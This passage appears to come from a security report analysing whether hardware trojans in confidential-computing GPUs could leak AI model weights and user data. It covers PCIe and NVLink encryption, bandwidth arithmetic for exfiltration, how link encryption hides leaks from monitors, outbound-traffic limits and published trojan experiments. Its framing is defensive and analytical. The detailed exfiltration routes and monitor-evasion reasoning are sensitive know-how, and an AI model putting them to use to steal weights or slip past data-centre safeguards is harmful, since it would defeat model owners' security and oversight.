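This comparison assumes that the owner would use the same servers either way. But confidential computing might make an owner too confident and lead it to put its model on servers it would otherwise have avoided. If the alternative was a well-guarded private server with a 0.5% chance of compromise, moving to the less trustworthy host could raise the risk to as much as 1%.

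ANSSI says confidential computing can make attacks harder, but does not consider it secure enough against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks. It advises users facing that threat to avoid shared infrastructure run by providers they can't trust, and to use confidential computing as an extra protection on dedicated hardware. For highly sensitive data, it also advises them to consider the security of the whole hardware and software supply chain.

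Confidential computing still protects uncompromised GPUs against curious administrators, ordinary malware on the host and people who tap the PCIe connection. These attackers are probably much more common than those who can alter a GPU's circuits.

Some other attacks on confidential systems take fewer resources than planting a trojan. Gu and colleagues cite a series of flaws in AMD's and Intel's CVM technologies. They note that an attacker who breaks into the CVM also undermines the GPU's protection, because the CVM holds the sensitive data before sending it to the GPU. Vendors can fix many such flaws by updating firmware or microcode (the CPU's low-level control code). As they do, trojans become relatively more attractive to attackers, because an update can't remove them.

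Some data stays protected even if the host is compromised and the GPU has a trojan. With bounce buffers, data that the CVM never sends to the GPU stays private, and so does the memory of other CVMs on the same machine. The trojan also can't decrypt traffic between other CVMs and GPUs without trojans, because each session has its own keys.

What else a trojan can expose depends partly on how the owner delivers the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two arrangements. In one, a program in the CVM decrypts the stored weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator. The accelerator never receives the storage key, so a trojan in it can't use that key to decrypt other models. In the other, the accelerator gets the storage key and decrypts the weights itself. This removes the need to trust the CPU with the plaintext, but a trojan could leak the key along with the weights. An owner can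 limit the damage by using a different key for each model.

A valid authentication tag shows that nobody changed a result on its way to the CVM, but not that the GPU calculated it correctly. A malicious GPU has the session keys, so it can put a valid tag on a false result. A trojan that only copies data would have no reason to falsify results, so correct results are not evidence that the weights are safe.

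## Do encrypted PCIe and NVLink links help?

Link encryption stops an attacker who taps the wires between chips, but not a trojan inside the GPU. The GPU is one end of the encrypted channel, so a trojan there can use the channel just as the chip's other circuits do. Newer PCIe standards let a confidential VM give a GPU direct access to the VM's private memory, which would expose more data if that GPU had a trojan.

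IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) is the standard for encrypting PCIe traffic. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) is the standard for checking a device and admitting it to a CVM's trusted domain. Intel implements both in TDX Connect, and AMD does so in SEV-TIO.

### How does a CVM admit a GPU?

Intel (2025) sets out the process in its TDX Connect specification:

1. The TDX module, which is trusted Intel software on the CPU, opens an SPDM session with the GPU. The GPU sends its certificates and signed measurements of its firmware. The hypervisor carries the messages, but can't read or alter them once the two sides have agreed on keys.
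2. The module generates random 256-bit keys for the PCIe link. It gives them to the GPU and to the root port, which is the CPU's end of the link. PCIe has three classes of packet, and each class needs one key per direction, which makes six keys.
3. The hypervisor configures the GPU and asks the module to lock the configuration. If a security setting changes after that, the GPU must enter an error state and stop exposing the CVM's data.
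4. The CVM checks the certificates, the measurements and a report of the locked configuration. Because these arrive through the hypervisor, the module compares their hashes with ones it recorded earlier.
5. If the CVM is satisfied, it accepts the address mappings that connect the GPU to its private memory. The module then tells the GPU to start.

SEV-TIO works in much the same way, with AMD's security processor in place of the TDX module.

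Once the GPU is running, each encrypted packet carries a T bit, which is 1 if the packet came from a trusted domain. The root port decrypts the packet, checks that nobody has altered it, and passes the T bit to the IOMMU. If the bit is 1, the IOMMU uses address tables that the TDX module controls. Otherwise it uses the hypervisor's tables, which can't give access to private memory.

The T bit shows only whether the sender is trusted. Intel notes in its guide for device makers that no bit shows whether the destination is trusted, and calls this a known limitation. A GPU that works as designed can't determine from an address whether the memory there is private or shared.

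### Where does the encryption end?

IDE has two modes. Link IDE encrypts traffic between neighbouring ports, so a switch along the route has to decrypt it. Selective IDE encrypts traffic end to end. TDX Connect uses only selective IDE, which keeps switches out of the trusted computing base. AMD likewise gives the keys only to the root port and the device, so anything between them receives only ciphertext and can't change it undetected.

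An interposer on an encrypted link can't read the data, but it can still read packet headers, which include the destination address and the amount of data. PCIe 6.0 added an option to encrypt part of the header, but the TDX Connect hosts described in Intel's 2023 guide did not support this option.

Suppose a trojan sends a copy of some weights to a shared page. The GPU's link hardware encrypts the packet, so an interposer records only ciphertext. The root port then decrypts the packet, and the CPU stores the weights in the shared page as plaintext. The host can read them even though the link encryption worked correctly.

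With bounce buffers, results from a GPU that works as designed are still encrypted when they reach host memory. IDE encrypts data only as far as the root port. After that, confidentiality depends on the CPU's own encryption, which protects private pages but not shared ones.

### Can an admitted GPU still write to shared memory?

TDISP allows a running device to send DMA requests only over its assigned encrypted stream and with the T bit set to 1. On Intel systems, a trojaned GPU could break this rule, because Intel's guide makes the device responsible for following it.

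The CPU enforces only part of the rule. According to the same guide, a TDX Connect host rejects untrusted requests to private memory but accepts trusted and untrusted requests to shared memory. This is consistent with the 2025 specification, in which the hypervisor still manages the address tables for untrusted requests. A compromised hypervisor could therefore give the GPU memory to write to, as it can with bounce buffers.

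PCIe has an optional setting that limits an encrypted stream to packets with the T bit set. Intel's 2023 hosts did not support it. Even if they had, it would not have blocked packets sent outside that stream.

AMD's white paper says that the IOMMU checks an admitted device's requests as if they came from the CVM. A CVM can write to its own shared pages, so the GPU probably can too, although the white paper does not discuss untrusted writes by an admitted device.

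TDISP could, however, let the CPU enforce a stricter rule. With bounce buffers, the GPU has to write to shared memory to return its results, so the CPU can't block those writes. Under TDISP, an admitted GPU can return results straight to private memory, so a CPU could reject every DMA write from that GPU to shared memory. This would work even if the GPU were malicious.

Such a filter would have some gaps:

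- TDX Connect does not support trusted interrupts, so the CPU would still have to accept some untrusted packets from the GPU.
- The host may still control part of the device. AMD describes devices whose main function belongs to the host's driver while CVMs use virtual functions. Circuits on the device keep the two apart, and a trojan could bypass them.
- TDISP lets the host read any device memory that the device has not designated as trusted. A trojan could leave a copy there without writing to host memory at all.

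### What does direct access to private memory add?

A GPU that uses bounce buffers receives only the data that the CVM sends it, but an admitted GPU can read the CVM's private memory directly. An admitted GPU with a trojan might read prompts waiting to be processed, login credentials, or the keys to stored weights. It could also change the CVM's program after the customer has verified it.

How much of the CVM's memory the GPU could reach depends on the CPU and on how the owner sets up the CVM. Under TDX Connect, the GPU's trusted address tables lead to the same tables that the CPU uses for the CVM's private memory, so by default the GPU can probably reach most or all of it. The 2025 specification lets the owner limit this by dividing the CVM into smaller virtual machines and assigning the GPU to one of them. The GPU then has only that machine's permissions. On AMD systems, the CVM can limit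 the GPU to some pages by supplying its own page tables for the GPU.

These limits matter to an owner who keeps the storage key in the CVM so that the GPU never receives it. Once the CVM admits the GPU, the key is safe from a trojan only if the key is in memory the GPU can't reach.

The main reason to accept this exposure is speed. In tests on NVIDIA's B200, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* found that the CPU used only about one core at a time to encrypt each GPU's traffic, which limited transfers to roughly 10 gigabytes per second. Direct access would avoid this CPU encryption. But if a model fits in GPU memory, its weights are loaded once and little data crosses PCIe afterward, so an owner worried about trojans might reasonably keep using bounce buffers.

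### How well does NVLink protect data between GPUs?

NVIDIA has added more encryption between GPUs with each generation:

| System | CPU to GPU | GPU to GPU over NVLink |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, Protected PCIe mode (eight GPUs) | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell, multi-GPU mode (up to eight GPUs) | Encrypted, through bounce buffers or with IDE and TDISP where supported | Encrypted |
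| Vera Rubin NVL72 (72 GPUs) | Encrypted | Encrypted |

The Hopper and Blackwell entries come from Nertney and Mandakolathur. VentureBeat reports that the Rubin rack encrypts every bus, including the whole NVLink fabric.

In Hopper's Protected PCIe mode, an interposer on NVLink or a trojan in one of the four NVSwitch chips that connect the GPUs could read the traffic. Blackwell's NVLink encryption should prevent both. In the B200 tests, the median time for a small GPU-to-GPU write rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds with confidential mode on, which is some evidence that the encryption is active.

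That study measured performance and did not check whether the protections hold. Gu and colleagues studied security, but multi-GPU mode and trusted device access were unavailable on their H100 server, so their results provide little evidence about either feature.

### What could one trojaned GPU get from its peers?

NVLink encryption doesn't hide data from the GPU that receives it. When an owner splits a model across several GPUs, a single trojaned one gets different data depending on the method:

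| Method | Weights on each GPU | Data it receives from other GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism (splits the matrices within each layer) | A slice of every layer | Combined activations from every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism (gives each GPU a group of layers) | All the weights in its layers | Activations entering its layers |
| Expert parallelism (spreads out a model's specialised subnetworks, or experts) | All the weights in its experts | Activations sent to its experts |
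| Data parallelism (gives each GPU a full copy) | The whole model | Little or none when running a trained model |

Tensor parallelism exposes the most user data. Each GPU computes part of a layer's output, and the system adds the parts together. With eight GPUs, the result is:

y = y₁ + y₂ + … + y₈

Every GPU then receives the full sum, y. A trojan in one of the eight could copy about an eighth of the weights, but it would have access to activations for every request the group handled.

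The B200 study recommends combining data and expert parallelism for speed, because this sends less encrypted traffic between GPUs. Each GPU then keeps a full copy of the attention weights, which relate different parts of the input to each other, and only some of the experts. A trojan in one GPU would expose more of the attention weights than it would under tensor parallelism, but probably less user data, because each GPU handles attention for only some of the requests.

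A trojaned GPU might also try to read its peers' memory. The same study measured one B200 reading another's memory over encrypted NVLink, so these reads are a normal feature. The study did not test whether an uncompromised GPU blocks reads of memory that the program has not shared. If uncompromised GPUs do block them, the trojan gets only the weights stored on its own GPU and the data that GPU normally receives. Otherwise, one trojaned GPU could collect the whole model.

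### Is trusted device access in use yet?

In August 2025, NVIDIA's GPU software supported only bounce buffers. It also limited each CVM to one GPU, except in Hopper's Protected PCIe mode, according to that month's release notes. NVIDIA's white paper, updated the same month, described IDE and TDISP as an option for Blackwell GPUs with compatible CPUs, firmware and drivers, but elsewhere placed them "in the future".

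CPU makers have moved faster. AMD lists trusted device access through TDISP as a feature of its EPYC 9005 server processors, and Intel includes TDX Connect in TDX 2.0.

Software support was still incomplete in early 2026. The patch series *PCI/TSM: coco/sev-guest*, by the Linux developer Alexey Kardashevskiy, lists the planned phases of the work. The first three are link encryption, the procedure for locking and accepting a device, and secure access to memory and device registers. In February 2026, he was submitting code for the second phase.

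The B200 study used bounce buffers in June 2026 and reported that hardware and driver support for TDISP was "not yet shipping on this stack". Many confidential GPU servers therefore probably still use bounce buffers in late 2026, although newer systems such as Rubin may differ.

### Does link encryption make a trojan harder to spot?

Link encryption can help the trojan, because it also hides traffic from a monitor placed on the link to look for leaks. With bounce buffers and no link encryption, legitimate transfers of model data look random, so a plaintext copy of a tensor would stand out. With PCIe link encryption (IDE), that copy would look random too.

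A monitor without the link keys could still read the packet headers, unless the system encrypted those too. It could record how much data the GPU sent and to which addresses, but it could not read the data. If the owner gave the monitor the keys, it could read everything that crossed the link, so it would have to be part of the trusted computing base. The alternative is to inspect the data after the root port decrypts it, which would require the CPU maker to build the check into the processor.

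## How much data could leave, and what must the host do with it?

A group of trojaned GPUs could copy a very large model into host memory in a few minutes using only 1% of their PCIe capacity. Malware on the host would then have to send the copy over the network, which could take from minutes to months, depending on how much outbound traffic the operator allows. A limit on that traffic can therefore protect the weights even if both the GPU and the host are compromised, provided the limit is enforced by someone who relies on neither.

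### How long does the local copy take?

The time needed to move data across a link is:

time = data size / (link bandwidth × fraction used)

Data size is the number of bytes to copy. Link bandwidth is the most data the link can carry per second in one direction, and the fraction used is the share of that bandwidth the copy takes up.

A PCIe 5.0 x16 link has 16 lanes. Each carries 32 billion bits per second, and 128 of every 130 bits are data, which gives about 63 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in each direction. At 1% of that rate, copying 80 GB, the whole memory of an H100, takes:

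80 / (63 × 0.01) ≈ 127 seconds

A model of 1 terabyte (1,000 GB) has to be split across several GPUs. With eight GPUs, each holds 125 GB and has its own link. If all eight have the trojan and copy at the same time, the whole model takes:

125 / (63 × 0.01) ≈ 198 seconds

The 1% figure is only an illustration. At a hundredth of that speed, the copy would take about five and a half hours, and a model in regular use may stay loaded for much longer. The speed of the PCIe link is therefore not much of an obstacle to stealing weights.

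### Does confidential mode slow the copy down?

Confidential mode slows down legitimate transfers between the CPU and the GPU, but probably not a trojan's. Measured speeds for legitimate transfers vary widely:

| System | Speed in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Early H100 systems | About 4 GB/s |
| H100 NVL, measured by Yang and colleagues | Up to 3.03 GB/s |
| B200, from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | About 10 GB/s |
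| B300, measured by Yin and Wang | 40.4 GB/s |

CPU encryption seems to be the main bottleneck on the older systems. Yang and colleagues found that one core of their Intel processor could encrypt 3.36 GB/s, just above the fastest transfer they recorded.

The B200 figures come from a June 2026 study by Confidential.ai, which ran each test on one eight-B200 server with confidential computing on and off, keeping the disks and GPUs the same. Transfers of 64 megabytes reached 9.64 GB/s, but transfers of 4 kilobytes reached only 0.13 GB/s because each transfer has a fixed setup time. Using more CPU threads did not help, as transfers from the GPU to the CPU ran at 10.7 GB/s with one thread and 9.8 GB/s with sixteen.

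Another passage in the study gives a conflicting figure of 3.5 GB/s for confidential transfers to the GPU, compared with 51.6 GB/s with confidential mode off. The figure of about 10 GB/s has better support because two separate sets of measurements agree on it.

The slow transfers have little effect once a model is loaded. In the same study, well-configured servers lost about 1–3% of their throughput when running models in confidential mode. Poorly configured software lost 30–40%, and training on eight GPUs lost 10–13%.

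None of these speeds limits a trojan. A trojan that writes plaintext skips the encryption, so it isn't limited by the CPU core that does the encrypting. Legitimate transfers at 10 GB/s also leave more than four-fifths of a 63 GB/s link free.

### Why are activations harder to collect than weights?

Weights don't change while a model is in service, so an attacker needs to copy them only once. But the GPU produces new activations for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes.

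Consider a model with 80 layers that passes a list of 8,192 numbers, called a hidden state, from each layer to the next. At two bytes per number, one hidden state per layer comes to:

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 MB per token

A full record would be larger, because each layer also computes other intermediate values.

In the B200 study, an eight-GPU server running a 229-billion-parameter model produced about 2,500 tokens per second. At that speed, the 80-layer model would generate about 3.3 GB of hidden states per second, or 283 terabytes a day. Eight PCIe links at 1% of their capacity would have just enough bandwidth to carry this to the host, but storing it or sending it over the network would be much harder.

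At roughly four bytes per token, the text of the same server's replies would total less than 1 GB a day. An attacker who wants to know what users are asking therefore has far less to send than one who wants the activations or the weights.

### What has to happen after the copy reaches the host?

Before the attacker has the model, the malware still has to recognise the data, keep it and send it.

The host may have to do some work to recognise the leaked data, because the shared memory also contains ordinary encrypted transfers and the CVM keeps reusing the same pages. A raw copy of GPU memory might also lack the labels that a model file uses to identify each matrix, though this would matter less to an attacker who already knew the model's layout.

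Storing the copy could also be a problem. The server that Yang and colleagues used had 1 terabyte of main memory and a 960-gigabyte drive. A 1-terabyte model would not fit on the drive and would fill the memory. Many servers have more storage, but anyone checking would still find a copy of that size hard to overlook.

If the malware can't store the whole model, it has to send each part before the next one arrives, so the network connection limits how fast the GPUs can copy data out. Eight GPUs copying at 1% of their link speed would produce about 5 GB/s, which is four times what a 10-gigabit network connection can carry.

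### How much does an outbound limit help?

Network speeds are usually given in bits, with eight bits to a byte, so a limit of 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) allows 1.25 GB/s. At that rate, a 1-terabyte model takes 800 seconds to leave. The table gives the times for stricter limits, assuming that the attacker gets all the allowed bandwidth.

| Outbound limit | 1 TB | 1 TB compressed 16-fold |
|---|---|---|
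| 10 Gbit/s | 800 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days | 14 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 6 days |

The last column is there because an attacker could compress the weights before sending them. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports 16-fold compression of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with little loss of accuracy after some retraining. How well this carries over to the largest models is uncertain. The paper's results suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, but many companies already run their models in compressed form, which leaves less to gain. An operator choosing a limit should probably assume the attacker can compress the weights substantially.

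Slowing a theft down also gives defenders more time to notice it. Brown and colleagues model this with a fixed chance, p, of detecting the attacker on any given day. The chance that a theft lasting T days succeeds is:

(1 − p)ᵀ

If the chance of detection is 1% each day, a one-day theft succeeds 99% of the time, while a 200-day theft succeeds about 13% of the time. The real chance is unlikely to be this constant, but the calculation shows why a slow theft is much riskier for the attacker.

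*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) divides thefts by speed. A fast theft finishes before anyone can respond. A theft that takes days or weeks gives a security team time to intervene, and one that takes months or years may yield a model that is no longer worth much. In the paper's example of a fast theft, 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. For a 1-terabyte model, that is only 100 megabytes per server, so a limit has to apply to the data centre's total traffic as well as to each machine.

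### Can the limit be low enough?

A limit on total outgoing traffic works no matter how the attacker got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the basic argument that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB. However, a strict limit can also interfere with sending customers their replies.

Rinberg and colleagues write that traffic in and out of a typical provider's data centres is often hundreds of gigabytes per day. A rough calculation gives a similar number. Brown and colleagues assume that an average text user receives ten pages a day, or about 5,000 words. At six bytes per word, ten million such users would receive 300 GB a day, and images, audio or video would add much more.

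With a limit of 300 GB a day, a 1-terabyte model could leave in just over three days, or in five hours if the attacker compressed it 16-fold. But that would use the entire allowance, so customers would stop getting replies. At a tenth of the allowance, the compressed model would take about two days. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 forum post, similarly argues that even if a limit can't be low enough to rule out theft, the attacker has to control a large share of the outgoing traffic, which could be a serious obstacle.

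The limit works best when the model is much larger than the output it has to send. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest of RAND's five security levels, states this assumption explicitly. It puts the weights in isolated "weight enclaves", where hardware limits the rate at which data can leave, and says that operators need other controls if the assumption fails. The assumption is more likely to hold for a company using a model for its own research than for one serving millions of customers.

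Operators can also reduce the output. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its replies, or summarising results before they leave the enclave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes that the most capable model send only short answers to questions from a weaker model, which then writes the full reply. This allows a much lower output limit for the stronger model, but customers would get text written by the weaker one.

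Rinberg and colleagues propose another option, a separate, trusted server that compares each outgoing reply with what the model should have produced. In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, this limited the data an attacker could secretly send out to less than 0.5% of the traffic. They estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. (They give the daily traffic as "1000Gb", but the estimate is correct only if this means gigabytes.) The check could work even if the GPU had a trojan, because a trojan that only copies data doesn't change the replies. However, every route out of the data centre must go through the check.

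These measures do little to protect user data. One server handles less than a gigabyte of text a day, so a limit that delays the theft of a terabyte by months would still let a day's text out.

### Who has to enforce the limit?

Malware that controls the host can probably switch off any limit set in the host's software. The limit therefore has to be in separate equipment, such as a network device the host can't reconfigure. It also has to cover backup and management connections.

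Relying on an outbound limit brings back some of the trust that confidential computing was supposed to remove. The limit can stop an outsider who has broken into the host, but it is little use against a cloud provider that wants to steal the model, because the provider runs the network as well as the servers and its staff could carry out a disk. A model owner worried about the provider would need to have someone else control the network and guard the building, or to own the data centre.

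Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware backdoors installed during manufacturing can "bypass all other security mechanisms". A limit on outgoing data at the edge of an enclave is a partial exception, because it doesn't depend on the GPU.

The draft standard requires each weight enclave to fit in one building, and anything too large for the outbound limit to travel on encrypted physical media. This might make it impractical to train one model across several sites, because the sites have to send each other large updates. The draft lists this as an open question.

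Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it had introduced "preliminary" outbound limits. It said the limits had already helped it understand how data leaves its systems, and that it expected to lower them until stealing weights undetected became very difficult. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* adds that security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. These measures were part of a security standard that is not meant to stop states that specifically target the company, so they are not evidence that current limits would defeat an attacker able to plant a hardware trojan.

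Full isolation is further off. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, but they lacked matching physical security. It planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future".

### Do storage limits and host hardening help?

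Storage limits leave the malware less room to keep a copy. They are more useful for protecting activations, which are lost if nobody saves them, than weights, which stay on the GPU while the model is loaded, so a trojan might be able to copy them again. Without disks, the server has to fetch the model over the network each time it restarts. The operator can't remove main memory, because the CVM and the host both need it.

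Host hardening is meant to keep the malware from running. The draft standard allows only tested, signed and approved software inside a weight enclave. This would block ordinary malware, but not necessarily an attacker who exploits a flaw in an approved program or takes over the approval process. Testing and signing every change also slows engineers who need to update the software often.

Anthropic uses a similar list of approved programs on its devices, but says that the list and its monitoring software block "less sophisticated malware". It also requires a second person to approve any employee's access to model weights. This makes it harder for one dishonest employee to get the weights through official channels, but a trojan copies them without using those channels.

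Hardening the host is most useful to an owner who runs the whole server, as in NVIDIA's bare-metal mode. A customer renting a confidential VM usually can't control or inspect the host's software, and a hostile operator could approve its own malware.

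## What evidence is there that such a trojan could be built?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated this attack on a commercial GPU. The closest experiments used smaller and simpler chips. In one, a tiny circuit switched off a processor's memory protection. In another, a malicious circuit block copied the memory of a protected environment. These results make a GPU trojan look technically plausible, but there is much less evidence about whether an attacker could insert a working one into a modern GPU.

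The lack of a demonstration is only weak evidence against the attack. To test the attack properly, researchers would need NVIDIA's design files and a production run at an advanced foundry. The existing design is also hard to study. Gu and colleagues found NVIDIA's confidential mode proprietary, highly complex and "difficult to inspect". An attacker who had built such a trojan would also want to keep it secret.

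### What have attacks on real GPUs shown?

Two published attacks on NVIDIA GPUs are relevant, although neither uses a hardware trojan.

NVIDIA GPUs contain small auxiliary processors for jobs such as power management. Zhu (2017) ran altered microcode on one of them and showed that a compromised processor could still do its normal work while using DMA to read and write any part of the CPU's memory.

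The attack relied on unrestricted DMA, so a properly configured IOMMU would stop it. Current confidential GPUs should also reject the altered microcode, because NVIDIA has not signed it. Neither defence would stop a trojan that writes to shared pages.

Researchers at the University of Toronto developed the second attack, GPUBreach. It uses RowHammer, in which a program accesses some rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. According to The Hacker News (2026), an ordinary program can use these flips to corrupt the GPU's address tables and access all of the GPU's memory. It can then exploit bugs in NVIDIA's driver to take full control of the computer, even with the IOMMU on.

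GPUBreach shows that the IOMMU can't fully contain a misbehaving GPU if the software that communicates with the GPU has bugs. But the attack flipped bits in GDDR6 memory, and the H100 uses high-bandwidth memory. NVIDIA can also fix driver bugs with an update. In confidential mode, the driver runs inside the CVM, so similar bugs would probably give the attacker control of the CVM rather than the host.

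### Which hardware experiments come closest?

Most of the hardware evidence comes from field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can change by loading a new design. Researchers can therefore test a trojan without paying a foundry to make a custom chip.

Three experiments each cover a different part of the GPU attack. King, Tucek and colleagues altered a processor (*Designing and implementing malicious hardware*). Gross, Jacob and colleagues put a trojan in an accelerator beside a processor (*Breaking TrustZone memory isolation and secure boot through malicious hardware*, 2021). Raparti and Pasricha designed a trojan for the network that connects a chip's cores (*Lightweight Mitigation of Hardware Trojan Attacks in NoC-based Manycore Computing*).

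| Experiment | Platform | Guarantee broken | Extra hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and colleagues | Leon3 processor on an FPGA, running Linux | Ordinary programs can't access the operating system's memory | 959 logic gates (0.05%) |
| Gross and colleagues | Xilinx Zynq UltraScale+, which combines Arm processor cores with an FPGA | Other hardware can't access the protected environment's memory | No figure |
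| Raparti and Pasricha | Model of an on-chip network, analysed with FPGA design software | Data goes only to its intended recipient | 1.3% of the area of a network interface |

#### Switching off memory protection

In 2008, King and colleagues designed the Illinois Malicious Processor by adding 68 lines to the 11,195 lines of source code for the Leon3, an open-source processor. The extra circuit let the attacker's program turn off the processor's permission checks. The program then found its own entry in the operating system's memory and gave itself administrator rights.

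A second version added 1,341 gates and could run hidden code inside the processor. The team used it to log in to the machine with a false password. In simulation, the same hardware stole users' passwords and sent them over the network.

In these attacks, as would be the case in the GPU attack, the circuit only has to break one protection, and ordinary software carries out the rest of the attack. King and colleagues contrast this approach with an earlier trojan from IBM, which took 406 gates in simulation but could only leak keys from one kind of encryption circuit.

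They also measured how much the second version slowed the machine. When an attacker briefly used it to log in and steal a file, other programs ran 1.34% slower on average. Logging in with the real password and stealing the same file slowed them by 1.32%, so the trojan itself caused almost none of the slowdown. Leaving the hidden code active all the time slowed programs by 13%, mainly because it took up part of the processor's cache. A GPU trojan would not necessarily use the cache this way, but it would have to run for much longer than a quick login to copy a whole model.

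The experiment leaves out two of the hardest parts of the GPU attack. The team had the processor's complete source code, which few people have for an NVIDIA GPU. The trojan also only had to steal passwords and small files, rather than many gigabytes of weights.

#### Copying a protected environment's memory

TrustZone is Arm's technology for dividing a processor's software and memory into a "normal world" and a "secure world". Like confidential computing, it is meant to protect secrets even if an attacker controls the main operating system.

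Some chips combine Arm cores with an FPGA, and companies often buy ready-made circuit blocks to load into the FPGA. *On the Security Evaluation of the ARM TrustZone Extension* described how a malicious block from a supplier could exploit weaknesses in TrustZone on such chips. In *The Security of ARM TrustZone in a FPGA-Based SoC*, Benhani, Bossuet and Aubert (2019) then carried out six attacks on a prototype built with a Xilinx Zynq chip. Jacob, Heyszl and colleagues (2017) used a malicious block to break secure boot, the check that a machine starts only approved software, on a Zynq-7000.

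The Zynq-7000 has fewer protections than newer chips. Gross and colleagues therefore tested the Zynq UltraScale+, which has memory firewalls as well as Arm's equivalent of an IOMMU. They hid a trojan in an accelerator and used the manufacturer's software to restrict which memory the accelerator could access.

The restrictions failed for two reasons. The accelerator's fast connection to the processor bypassed the IOMMU, and the firewalls' settings did not distinguish the accelerator's requests from the processor's. The trojan could do three things that the protections should have prevented:

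- It copied all 8 megabytes of the secure world's memory. The team then searched the copy and recovered an encryption key.
- It changed the secure world's signature check, so that unapproved programs could run there.
- It stored the attacker's own keys in the chip, which then accepted the attacker's startup software as genuine.

The first result is probably the best evidence for the GPU attack. A trojan in an accelerator copied plaintext from a protected environment on a commercially available chip, and the team found a secret in the raw copy. But the trojan depended on a mistake in how the chip was set up. The team could block the memory attacks by changing the firewall settings and clearing the processor's cache whenever it left the secure world. They also noted that Intel's comparable chip, the Stratix 10, lacks the connection they used and sends all the FPGA's memory requests through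 an IOMMU equivalent.

The GPU attack is easier in one respect, because it would not need a similar mistake on the CPU side. However, the trojan would have to defeat the GPU's own encryption rule and copy far more data. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, 10,000 times the amount that Gross and colleagues copied.

#### Duplicating data inside a chip

The design by Raparti and Pasricha comes closest to what the GPU trojan has to do with the data. Chips with many cores often use an internal network to carry packets of data between the cores and memory. Their trojan is in the interface between a core and this network. It sends a copy of a packet to a malicious program on another core, while the original still reaches its destination.

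Raparti and Pasricha estimated that the trojan would need 15 more flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit) and 14 more lookup tables (the FPGA's basic logic units). The interface component they modified originally had 258 flip-flops and 535 lookup tables, so the increases are about 6% and 3%. The paper's overall figure for area is lower, at 1.3%, perhaps because it measures something different. The trojan is small by either measure, and it did not slow the component down. They write that an earlier trojan, which other researchers designed for the network's routers, needed about 4% more area.

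This is a design study, so it doesn't show data theft from a working chip. The copied packets stay on the chip, where another program collects them, whereas in the GPU attack the copy has to leave through PCIe. GPUs also have internal connections between their compute units, memory and PCIe interface, but NVIDIA publishes too little about them to tell how closely they resemble the network in this study.

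### Do trojans in AI accelerators steal weights?

Researchers have designed trojans specifically for neural-network hardware, but the best-known examples change a model's answers rather than copy its weights. Clements and Lao (2018) describe *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* as the first work on the subject. In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) attacked FINN, an open-source compiler that turns a trained network into an FPGA design.

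| | Clements and Lao | Ahmed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Recognising handwritten digits | Recognising handwritten digits and objects in small photos |
| **Effect** | The network mislabels an input the attacker chose | Accuracy falls by 0.9 to 82.8 percentage points |
| **Size of the change** | An average of 0.03% of the neurons in one layer | Up to 6.7% more lookup tables and 7.5% more flip-flops |
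| **What the attacker needs** | The network's design and weights | Control of the compiler, but not the trained model |

The 0.03% figure is a share of neurons rather than circuit area, so it can't be compared directly with the other overheads. Clements and Lao also mention that a trojan could give an attacker access to the trained model, but the attack they tested only changed its predictions.

Ahmed and colleagues ran their trojan on a PYNQ-Z1, a small FPGA board. In the worst case, the digit network's accuracy fell from 92.96% to 10.12%, about the accuracy of random guessing among ten digits. The board's speed stayed close to normal, and its power use changed by no more than 9 milliwatts. The trojan increased the circuitry by a smaller percentage in the larger of their two networks, which suggests that such a trojan takes up a smaller share of a bigger design.

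Another trojan, which Ahmed and colleagues attribute to Warnecke and others, comes closer to weight theft. It altered the part of a Xilinx AI accelerator that loads data. With only 0.24% more circuitry, it intercepted selected model parameters, which made the accelerator misclassify its inputs. The trojan did not export the parameters, but it shows that a small circuit can pick out a model's weights as they enter an accelerator.

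Copying a model's weights may be simpler than usefully changing its answers. To produce a particular wrong answer, Clements and Lao's attacker has to work out how each change will affect the rest of the network. Designing a trojan that copies raw memory requires no knowledge of the model, so an attacker could do it before the model exists.

### What would be harder on a data-centre GPU?

The trojan's size is probably not the main obstacle. King and colleagues' baseline processor had about 1.8 million gates, and they expected the percentage overhead to shrink on larger chips. On a chip with a billion gates, 959 extra gates would add about 0.0001%. A GPU trojan might need many more to handle fast streams of data, but it would still be a tiny part of the chip. The GPU already has copy engines that can read protected memory and write to the host, so the attacker would not have to add all of that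 circuitry.

Speed is a bigger problem, because each step of a chip's work has to finish within one clock cycle. The Leon3 ran at 40 megahertz, which allows 25 nanoseconds per cycle. Data-centre GPUs run at over 1 gigahertz, so they have less than 1 nanosecond. A trojan that delayed signals on one of the GPU's slowest paths could cause errors or make the GPU fail its speed tests.

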